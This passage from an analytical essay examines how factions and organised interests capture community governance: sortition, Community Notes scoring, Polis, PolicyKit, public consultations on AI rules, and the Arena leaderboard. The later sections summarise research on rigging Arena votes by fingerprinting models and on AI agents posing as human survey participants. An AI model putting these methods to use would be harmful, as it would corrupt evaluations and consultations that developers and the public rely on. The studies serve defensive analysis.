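| | Members | Turnout | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 |

The faction makes up 2% of the community but casts 50.5% of the votes because so few other members vote. If 5% of the other members voted, the faction's share would drop to 17%.

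Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot. If a faction makes up 2% of a community, a random panel of 1,000 members would include about 20 people from the faction, and usually between 11 and 29. The faction's enthusiasm doesn't increase its share of the panel, because nobody can volunteer for it.

That result assumes everyone drawn agrees to serve, but in practice most people decline. Devillers, Vrydagh and colleagues describe a citizens' panel on transport in Brussels whose organisers invited 8,000 randomly chosen residents. Only 377 accepted, under 5%. If 2% of the people invited, or 160, had belonged to a faction and half of them had accepted, the faction would have supplied 80 of the 377 volunteers. A panel of 100 drawn from those volunteers would have had about 21 faction members instead of two.

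Self-selection then returns, though more weakly than in an open vote, because the faction can't send anyone who wasn't invited. Recruiting more supporters after the draw therefore doesn't help it.

A draw also needs a reliable list of members. If a fifth of the accounts on a forum's list are sockpuppets, about a fifth of the invitations will go to them, and their owners will probably accept. Sortition therefore still requires the identity checks implied by Douceur's argument.

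### What balancing can and cannot repair

Organisers usually correct a skewed pool of volunteers with quotas. If few young people volunteer, for example, those who do get a better chance of selection. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that uses survey data to estimate how likely each kind of person is to volunteer. If 2% of one group volunteer and 8% of another, a volunteer from the first group should have roughly four times the chance of selection, so that everyone in the population has a similar chance overall. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that correcting a skewed pool makes it mathematically impossible to give all volunteers exactly equal chances.

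The correction works only for traits the organisers record. If the Brussels faction had the same mix of ages and districts as everyone else, balancing by those traits would leave it with about 21 seats.

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether common quotas also balance opinions the quotas don't cover. They used software to draw panels from a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's spread of concern about climate change no better than random draws, even when the quotas included political party. Adding a quota for climate concern greatly reduced the mismatch.

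Kalayci and colleagues measured whether quotas reduce chance variation, since plain random draws already match their pool on average. They did not test whether quotas correct a pool in which activists are over-represented, which was the problem in Brussels. But if age, region and party predict a person's climate views so poorly, quotas based on them are unlikely to correct much of that skew either.

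Organisers can set quotas for opinions. The panel behind *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) was selected partly on political views and concern about climate change. According to the study, assemblies have seldom selected on political views and have been politically unbalanced as a result. But opinion quotas rely on honest answers. An activist who expects more activists to apply than the quota allows could claim to be undecided.

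A panel can also balance only a limited number of traits. Six age bands, two sexes, ten regions and four levels of education make 480 combinations, far more than a panel of 100 can include. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, list small samples and low acceptance rates among the reasons to doubt that such panels represent the public. Even a perfect random draw of 100 people could easily include from 40 to 60 supporters of a view that half the population holds.

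Under sortition, the organisers have the most power. They choose the list from which members are drawn, the traits to balance, the question and normally the experts who brief the panel. They may also choose replacements for members who leave, as the Manchester organisers did when they recruited seven people. A faction that cannot pack the panel therefore has good reason to lobby the organisers.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

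Like the Hugo counting rule, bridging-based ranking leaves participation open but changes how votes count. It favours support from people who usually disagree with each other. The largest example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough.

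The software predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general.
- *i*ᵤ is this rater's leniency.
- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The software estimates viewpoints from past ratings by choosing the values that best fit all the ratings together, without using labels for who is on the left or the right. A note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several further checks, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

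Suppose that raters have viewpoints of either +1 or −1, and that the mean and leniency together come to 0.2 for everyone. Two notes receive these ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the +1 side | 80 of 80 | 24 of 30 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the −1 side | 0 of 20 | 24 of 30 |
| All "helpful" ratings | 80 of 100 | 48 of 60 |
| Helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
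| Shown? | No | Yes |

Note A's average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The only values that fit are 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, so the model attributes much of the note's support to its viewpoint. Note B has the same 80% approval and 32 fewer "helpful" ratings, but both sides like it equally.

The real software also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is like starting each note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. Note B's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.6 × 60/69 ≈ 0.52, still high enough for the note to appear. With only ten equally favourable ratings, it would score about 0.32 and stay hidden. It would need about 18 to appear.

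This caution keeps a handful of friends from publishing a note, but also hides many good notes. X shows only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post they correct. Laprevotte recalculated the scores of 529,847 notes that had passed every other main test and found that a third would have reached 0.40 if they had kept receiving similar ratings.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, and a broad sample of raters judged them about as good as the notes that only X's rule had published. Past decisions would serve as precedents, so earlier raters' standards would help decide what later readers see.

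### A small group of volunteers does most of the work

Participation in Community Notes is very unequal. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that the top tenth of contributors had written 58% of all notes up to July 2025. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) attributes 36% of the notes written since 2024 and shown by X to the top 1% of authors. Rating matters more than writing, though, because writing many notes does not give a person power over which ones appear.

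Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) report in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* that a fifth of raters give about four-fifths of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most partisan. When they reran X's published code without the ratings of the ten most active raters, out of about 1.3 million, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that would otherwise have appeared (3%) did not.

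When the 10,000 most active raters were left out of one run, only 69% of the notes judged unhelpful in either run were judged unhelpful in both. The article describes this group as 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that a small, polarised group holds substantial power. Their simulation shows that the results depend on this group's ratings, but it is weaker evidence that the group steers the results, because deleting thousands of anyone's ratings would leave some notes with too few. Removing the same number of ratings at random would have helped to separate the two effects.

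### How many raters can suppress a note

Hiding a note is easier than publishing one, because a note without broad agreement stays hidden. In the example above, 15 extra "not helpful" ratings, split evenly between the two sides, would push note B below 0.40. If all the extra ratings came from one side, it would take about 19, because the model would attribute part of the opposition to viewpoint.

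Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested this on a larger scale. They ran X's code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. They had set each note's true helpfulness, so they could count the software's mistakes. Some simulated raters colluded by marking down helpful notes with one viewpoint and rating everything else honestly.

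When about 20% of raters colluded, almost none of the targeted notes appeared, while notes with the opposite viewpoint were unaffected. Hiding 90% of the targeted notes required between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from one side. X filters out raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but the filter failed once there were enough colluders to change the outcomes.

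Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count about 605,000 people who write or rate notes on X in a month, so five per cent would be roughly 30,000 accounts, each at least six months old and with a verified phone number. But the colluders in Truong and colleagues' simulation were trying to suppress a whole viewpoint, and a group that cared about only a few posts would need far fewer accounts. The simulation does not show that such collusion has happened.

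Attackers may also be able to get a bad note published. Laprevotte cites research showing that accounts can fake agreement between opposing camps. The accounts would first imitate how members of each camp rate notes, then support the same note.

X's staff have final power over this system because they set the thresholds, the penalty for few ratings and the conditions for joining. They publish the code and data, which let outsiders run all these tests. Meta uses a similar method but keeps its code closed. According to Laprevotte, Meta found its version too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries.

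### What AI-written notes have changed

X began allowing AI systems to write notes in 2025. People still do all the rating. The shift in authorship was fast:

| Period | AI's share of notes shown | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52%, from X's own system alone | Miller and colleagues |

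R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that the number of notes by people stayed roughly level in the first of these periods, so AI was adding to human notes and not yet replacing them. By May, Indicator, a publication about online deception, described the program as increasingly in the hands of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

The largest writer of Community Notes is X's own system. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it wrote 41% of proposed notes in June 2026. They trained parts of it on past ratings to predict which notes raters will like, and it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings, so it uses volunteers' time efficiently.

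Among posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to write an alternative. But AI may instead discourage people by writing notes first, since X's system wrote before everyone else on 60% of the posts where other writers also wrote notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues say that people's contributions to published notes remain far below their past peak.

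It is also unclear whether AI writes better notes. R Street Institute found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but AI systems and people choose different posts to write notes on. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found the opposite for one AI writer, as X showed 13.1% of its notes and 18.0% of people's. However, raters rejected fewer of the AI's notes, and the AI was at a disadvantage because its notes arrived later, and later notes collect fewer ratings.

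The company that designs the scoring rule now also runs the most successful writer under that rule. This combination of roles matters more for capture than authorship does. Miller and colleagues say their system uses only the public interface and faces the same limits as other AI writers, but those limits favour writers that are already succeeding. An AI writer with a 10% success rate, after subtracting notes judged unhelpful, may submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% may submit 500.

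Raters can reject any note, but they can choose only among notes that somebody has written. If one system writes most of the notes, its choice of posts and sources influences what readers see, even when every published note has broad support.

### Polis and the people who set its questions

Polis is open-source software for large online consultations. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to one another, so a few people cannot dominate by arguing at length. Taiwan's vTaiwan project used Polis in 2015 to find common ground on how to regulate Uber.

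The software places people who vote alike close together and divides them into a small number of opinion groups. It then scores each statement by estimating the chance that a member of each group agrees, and multiplying the results:

score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a group with very few votes from producing an extreme value. Take a group of 900 people and another of 100, all of whom vote on two statements:

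| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Total agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 855 agree | 10 agree | 865 | 0.95 × 0.11 ≈ 0.10 |
| Statement B | 630 agree | 70 agree | 700 | 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.49 |

Statement B wins easily, although 165 fewer people agree with it. A faction cannot push its own demand to the top by bringing in more supporters, because the other group still has to agree. But a faction that votes together may form a group of its own, and it can then lower the ranking of any statement it dislikes. In this example, 100 people out of 1,000 have something close to a veto. If the software had put everyone in a single group, statement A would have won, so the result depends heavily on how people are grouped.

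The organisers of a Polis consultation write the question, usually supply the first statements and can reject statements that participants submit. They also decide whom to invite and what to do with the results. Participants can agree only on statements they see, so if the organisers of a consultation on taxi apps never let through a statement about banning the apps, the results will not show whether people would have agreed to a ban.

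### Term limits

Term limits prevent people from staying in office too long, a problem that panels and scoring rules don't address because they apply to single decisions. Unlike a recall, which needs somebody to organise a petition against an administrator, a term limit takes effect without anyone having to antagonise the administrator. *Modular Politics* (Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021) lists term limits among the ordinary features of offline government that most community software lacks.

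Nobody appears to have measured the effects of term limits in online communities. Term limits would probably help most where many people want the job. English Wikipedia already loses administrators faster than it replaces them, so forcing out experienced ones could give each remaining administrator more power. A disciplined faction could also get around the limits by replacing one of its members with another every few years.

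Former officers may keep their influence through friendships and experience, which would fit Freeman's argument about informal elites. Under term limits, power therefore tends to go to whoever can supply the next candidates and to regulars who hold no office.

### Software for writing a constitution

Most online communities could not adopt these rules even if their members wanted to, because of the implicit feudalism that Schneider found in platform software. Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein (2020) built PolicyKit, which lets members write their own rules as short programs and checks each action against them before allowing it. For example, a rule might require a jury of three randomly chosen members to approve a new name for a discussion channel. The software then picks the jurors, counts their votes and, if they approve, changes the name, so the decision does not depend on an administrator's willingness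 to carry it out.

PolicyKit treats changes to the rules as a separate kind of action with its own requirements. A new community starts with one requirement for these changes, a simple majority vote. At the turnout in the opening example, the faction of 20,000 would have enough votes to rewrite the constitution. A two-thirds requirement would stop it from changing the rules on its own, but would also let it block changes that everyone else wanted. Giving the decision to a large random panel would protect the community better, if most of the people selected took part.

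*Modular Politics* proposes a common standard that would let communities assemble elections, juries and other procedures from ready-made parts and move them between platforms. Schneider and colleagues accept that people could use the same parts to build oppressive regimes. They suspect the result would still be more accountable than today's software, but had not tested this.

Both approaches still need an administrator at the start. A current administrator has to install PolicyKit and give it permission to act, so a founder who wants to keep control can refuse. After installation, members who can read and write code have an advantage over those who must trust someone else's explanation of a rule. The platform company can also disable the community's constitution by cutting off the access the software needs.

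## Could public input into AI behaviour be captured?

AI companies have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave but have kept the final say, much as a platform company does over a constitution its community writes. A faction that dominated one of these consultations could only have advised the company. Kharazian and colleagues' first condition for capture is that the target is worth capturing, and so far these consultations have hardly met it. No published case appears to show a faction taking one over, but that is weak evidence that consultations could resist an attempt.

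Public leaderboards that rank AI models by visitors' votes offer more direct evidence. A high rank is valuable enough for companies to pursue.

### Who took part and who decided

The main consultations so far have used recruited participants, not volunteers from the general public:

| Process | Who took part | Who set the questions | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | 1,002 US adults, recruited through a survey firm | Organisers wrote 21 opening statements and participants added the rest | The organisers |
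| Community forum on AI chatbots (Meta and Stanford University, 2023) | 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, recruited as representative samples | Meta and Stanford | Meta |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of principles for them to follow. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, to produce one from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that the sample matched American adults by age, gender, income and geography. Survey firms mostly rely on people who have signed up to answer questions, so the sample was not drawn at random from the whole population. The organisers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI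 nor discussed it with family or friends. This may have excluded a large minority, since only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

Participants voted on short statements in Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, which is the number of votes per statement.)

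The organisers made several choices that affected the outcome. They based seven of their opening statements on Anthropic's existing constitution. They then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they rejected a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. They ranked the rest by support across opinion groups and stopped at 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution.

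This process required more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that it is a kind of majority rule. The organisers used Polis's score, which multiplies together the agreement rates in each opinion group. With two groups, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If both groups liked a statement equally, about 85% of each had to agree, since 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723. A minority of about 15% could therefore keep a statement out, although a smaller one could still be outvoted.

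This made it easier to block a statement than to pass one. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each, so around 20 people could have excluded a statement by withholding their agreement, even if everyone else agreed with it. There is no sign that anyone tried this, and participants could not contact one another through Polis.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, with no loss of ability in language or mathematics. Anthropic nevertheless kept its own constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle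 from the project, about respect for disability rights.

In 2023, OpenAI also gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It later reported that the teams struggled to recruit participants across the digital divide. OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to continue the work and ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

In the team's largest published exercise, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the choice. Participants were not asked to read the company's rulebook, the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the rulebook, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of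 conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

A researcher, or sometimes an AI model, turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the rulebook. Staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. It argues that someone judging a single answer may not consider wider risks, such as large-scale, targeted political persuasion by chatbots. That is a fair reason for an internal review, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company rejected a proposal for safety or commercial convenience.

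Meta's forums allowed more discussion. Participants answered a survey, read briefing material, talked in small online groups, asked experts questions and then answered the survey again. Meta first used this method at scale in 2022, when more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. A 2024 forum on AI agents had almost 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants could change their minds after hearing other people's reasons, which OpenAI's ranking exercise did not allow. However, they responded to proposals that Meta and Stanford had prepared.

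The companies' own staff still write the rules. Anthropic employees wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, and Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that September. A company that invited anyone to comment on such a draft could receive fake comments, as the FCC did on net neutrality. The recruited panels were much less exposed to this risk.

### Rigging a leaderboard

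Anyone can vote on Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one, after which the site reveals the names. The software then gives each model a score *r*, chosen so that the following formula fits the votes as well as possible:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*_B − *r*_A)/400))

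On Arena, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to train models to give answers that Arena's voters like. The votes therefore indirectly influence how models behave, without any consultation.

A cheat who wants to promote one model must first work out which answers it wrote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that this is easy. The researchers trained simple software to recognise 22 models by the words they used, and with well-chosen prompts it identified most of them more than 95% of the time. In a simulation based on real votes, raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 dishonest votes. To cast them, the cheat had to submit about 206,000 prompts, because the target model appeared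 in only about one comparison in 66.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other 65 battles. The software calculates all scores together, so a vote between two models can change the score of a third. Suppose the target has often fought model V and won half the time. If the cheat votes for V against other models, V's score rises, and so does the target's, because it won half its battles against V.

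In their simulation, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about ten places with this method, but by about four when the cheat interfered only in the target's own battles. This assumed that the cheat could identify every model. In a more realistic test with 25 models and imperfect identification, two versions of the method raised a model by about five and three places on average. The models in the larger simulation started at about 92nd out of 129 on average, where scores are probably closer together than at the top, so ten places may represent a small difference in score.

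Min and colleagues tried discarding votes against a strong favourite, but the target model still rose by about six places. That filter would also discard honest votes for an underdog, which a new or improving model needs to rise. Another test looks for voters with unusual preferences, but a cheat could avoid it by also casting some ordinary votes.

Both studies used past data, and when the first appeared, in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard. It already looked for bots and limited how often people could vote, and it was adding logins and puzzles designed to stop automated voting. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began in September 2025 to remove votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In March 2026 it limited votes on AI-generated videos to the person who had written the prompt; previously, other members of a chat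 community could vote too.

People who bet on which company's model will lead the ranking also have a motive to cheat, as the companies do. An anonymous person has claimed online to have rigged votes to win such bets, but nobody appears to have confirmed the claim. The simulations are good evidence that someone could rig the leaderboard, but not that rigging has determined any model's position.

### The advantages of large companies

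A company can also gain from an open vote without casting dishonest votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million battles and found that Arena let developers privately test several unnamed versions of a model before releasing one. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

A simple calculation can separate the two ways in which private testing might help. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model. Their scores will differ slightly by luck. Against opponents of about equal strength, a score based on *n* votes has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of about:

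(400 / ln 10) × (2 / √*n*) ≈ 347 / √*n* points

With 1,000 votes per copy, the standard error is 11 points. The best of 27 results is typically about two standard errors above the average, so the luckiest copy would score about 22 points too high. If it then received another 10,000 votes, the error would shrink to about 22 × 1,000/11,000 = 2 points.

Arena made the same argument in its reply. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to almost nothing once enough new votes had arrived. It also objected that a chart showing gains of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose assumptions had nothing to do with Arena.

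The calculation supports Arena on luck, but a company's 27 versions are not really identical. The company can use private tests to find out which style voters prefer, and that advantage does not fade as more votes arrive. Arena considers private testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues think it encourages developers to please Arena's voters instead of improving the model generally. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response avoided the point. Willison argued that if companies can hide their weaker results, outsiders also learn less about how reliably those companies build good models.

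Llama 4 is an example of a model made to suit the voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version and promised to tighten its rules. The votes for the customised model may all have been genuine, but they were weak evidence of how voters would judge the model most people would use.

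Singh and colleagues also found that developers of closed models, which outsiders cannot download, received 61.4% of the data from battles. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models because it counted only fully open-source ones. The paper lists separately, at 29.7%, models whose developers release only the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Adding the 8.9% for fully open-source models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure of 40.9%. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how to describe the data and whether the imbalance matters.

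Access to data from Arena, which scores models using human votes, may matter because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. But as Arena pointed out, that test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The result shows that training on the data helps with questions like Arena's, but it doesn't show how much it would raise a model's Arena score.

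Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. Arena replied that Cohere had run nine private tests in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere ran the tests for the study, to measure how much private testing helped, and had never done so before.

Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. This gives Arena a reason not to offend the largest developers, whose private tests are the practice its critics most want to restrict, though it does not show that customers receive better scores.

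The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which it last updated on 30 April 2026, meet only some of the critics' demands:

| What Singh and colleagues proposed | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Developers receive private results and may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a limit on private versions | No limit except the system's capacity |
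| Remove equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every model that Arena removes | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. This helps correct scores that were high by luck, but not the scores of versions that a company selected to suit the voters. Arena says its calculation corrects for some models appearing more often. That may keep the scores fair, but the developers of those models can still collect more data.

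Since June 2026 Arena has also published rankings based on what happens when AI agents carry out tasks, such as how often users have to correct them. Votes alone do not decide these rankings, so a voting ring would have less influence on them. But Arena has to decide what counts as a failure, and it uses an AI judge for one measure. In October it changed how it calculated that measure, and many models changed position. Its explanation was reasonable, since the old method had given no credit to models that avoided errors altogether. The change still shows that the operator gains power over rankings, and voters lose it, when a site relies less on votes.

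### Three groups and three formats

AI companies could give the public more say through a panel drawn once, a standing community or an open vote. The table below lists the most likely way for each group to capture each format. Entries are labelled "Evidence" if something comparable has happened in an AI consultation or on Arena, and "Analogy" if the case for them rests on examples from other communities.

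| | One-off random panel | Standing community | Open vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | Accept invitations more readily (analogy: citizens' panels) | Stay when others leave (analogy: wikis) | Mobilise supporters (analogy: the Hugo Awards) |
| Power users | Pass a screen for familiarity with AI (evidence: the 2023 constitution) | Do most of the work and gain authority (analogy: Stack Overflow) | Vote more often (analogy: Community Notes) |
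| Organised interests | Set or influence the questions (evidence: AI companies did so) | Pay people to take part for years (analogy: open-source projects) | Exploit the rules (evidence: Arena) or buy votes (analogy: the FCC) |

Activists would find a one-off panel the hardest of the three to get into. They could sign up with a survey firm in advance, but they would have to make up 5% of its list to expect 5% of the places. They could still gain extra places by accepting invitations more often than other people, as in the Brussels example.

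Keeping activists out also deprives the panel of their expertise. An organisation of blind people, for example, will know more about how chatbots fail blind users than a random panel does. But a random panel will not necessarily neglect minorities, since the 2023 participants emphasised disability more than Anthropic had. A company could invite activists to brief the panel without giving them votes, though the organisers would then have to choose which activists to hear.

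The people who use AI most could have a disproportionate influence without organising. They might care more about a coding tool's speed than about how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager. OpenAI's exercise limited this effect by having each participant review between five and 20 prompts, so the most active participant reviewed at most four times as many as the least active. An open site could impose a similar cap, but only if it could stop people from opening extra accounts.

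Giving experienced users more weight is sometimes sensible. In November 2025 Arena introduced a ranking that uses only expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. That may be a better way to compare models on difficult work, but it would be a poor way to settle how a chatbot should discuss religion, where programmers have no special claim to decide for everyone else. A standing community could easily overlook this difference if it rewarded one kind of contribution with general authority, as Stack Overflow does with points.

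The organised interests that might capture public input include companies, governments and whole industries, but the AI company itself has the easiest route because it owns the model, writes the questions and reviews the answers. So far, the company's control resembles Schneider's implicit feudalism more than capture, because the public never had control that the company could take away. If a company promised a panel a binding decision and then chose the questions to get the answer it wanted, "capture" would be a fairer description.

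Other industries would want different things. A drug company might want a chatbot to mention its products, while a newspaper publisher might want it to send readers to the paper's site. Either could offer experts to brief a panel, or pay employees to take part in a standing community for years, which unpaid members could not match. In an open comment period, either could hire the kind of firm that supplied the FCC with false comments.

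A government usually doesn't need to capture a panel, because it can regulate the AI company or threaten to exclude it from the market. It might still value a consultation that seemed to show public support for a restriction. It could also intimidate participants, which would be easier in a standing community whose members were known than in a one-off panel that kept its members' names secret. The accusations of harassment on Chinese Wikipedia point to this risk, though only by analogy.

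### Panels that end and communities that stay

The main advantage of a one-off panel is that its members have no time to become entrenched. They hold no offices, know few of the other members and leave when the work is done. A faction would have to get its people selected and agree on a plan within days or weeks, and the people who contributed to the 2023 constitution had no place to talk to each other.

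This also leaves participants with less power than the organisers. They must take most explanations on trust, because they haven't had time to learn how training works or what a proposed rule would change. If the company drops their proposals six months later, no continuing body exists to object. Participants in OpenAI's exercise considered each prompt separately and did not have to decide what to do when two principles conflicted. In the 2023 constitution too, the organisers left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

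A standing community could do better on all of this. Its members could learn the subject, compare the company's promises with what its models do, and build friendships that make them harder to divide. The printers' union shows that such ties can help members hold leaders to account. But some members stay longer than others, and that alone can change who holds power.

Suppose a company fills a community with 1,000 people drawn by lot, and 50 of them are activists. Each year 40% of the ordinary members leave, but only 5% of the activists do. After *t* years, the activists' share is:

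50 × 0.95^*t* / (50 × 0.95^*t* + 950 × 0.6^*t*)

| Years | Activists left | Others left | Activists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 3 | 43 | 205 | 17% |
| 5 | 39 | 74 | 34% |

The numbers are invented, but a fair draw can lead to a lopsided community in this way even if nobody cheats or recruits. If the company replaced everyone who left with new people drawn by lot, the activists' share would reach only about 12% after five years, but it would keep rising towards 30% because activists would still stay longer than the others. Fixed terms would limit this by making the most persistent members leave too.

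Belgium's German-speaking community has combined the two formats since 2019. A council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former members of citizens' panels, serves for 18 months and chooses the subjects for new panels. The organisers lose much of their control over the agenda, and council members have little time to become entrenched. An AI company could copy this, but the council's permanent staff would gradually come to know more than its members, much as Michels would predict. The Belgian council also works with an elected parliament, which voters can punish for ignoring it, whereas users of a chatbot can only complain or switch to a competitor.

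An open vote lets everyone affected take part, so nobody has to trust a survey firm or a secret draw. It also reveals how strongly people feel, which random samples measure badly. These advantages matter when a company wants to collect ideas or find faults in its models. They matter less when it wants to know what most users prefer, because the people who vote may differ from those who don't.

### AI agents among the participants

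AI agents posing as people could enter any of the three formats. In a one-off panel, recruitment is the weak point, because survey firms usually deal with respondents only online. The political scientist Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI agent built to answer surveys had passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. His result does not show that any agents took part in the consultations by Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

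A few agents could have noticeably affected the 2023 constitution. An operator who controlled 5% of the participants, about 50 accounts, and made them vote on every statement would have had more than twice the votes needed to block some popular statements. Organisers could make this harder by drawing names from an official register and meeting participants in person or by video. Realistic fake video makes video meetings less reliable, and both measures have the usual drawbacks of strong identity checks.

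A standing community would give an operator time to build trust, as the person or group behind Jia Tan did with xz Utils. It would also give other members more time to notice something odd. An open vote offers little of this protection. Arena's researchers suggested ignoring repeated prompts, so that a cheat would need a new way to recognise the target model for every vote. They estimated the cost at about $2.20 a vote, or roughly $6,900 for 3,127 votes, not counting battles in which the target did not appear. An agent that could recognise models from any prompt would lower that cost.

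Real participants may also let a chatbot supply their reasons, as the senders of the letters about the Paramount merger may have done. If many people used the same company's chatbot for this, the company might mistake its own model's opinions for the public's and train the next model to repeat them.

The AI that reads the public's answers can also influence the result. OpenAI used a model to find where participants disagreed with the rulebook and to propose changes. OpenAI warned that a different model could give different results. Participants can't check this work, but outside researchers can repeat some of it with other companies' models because OpenAI has published the participants' responses.
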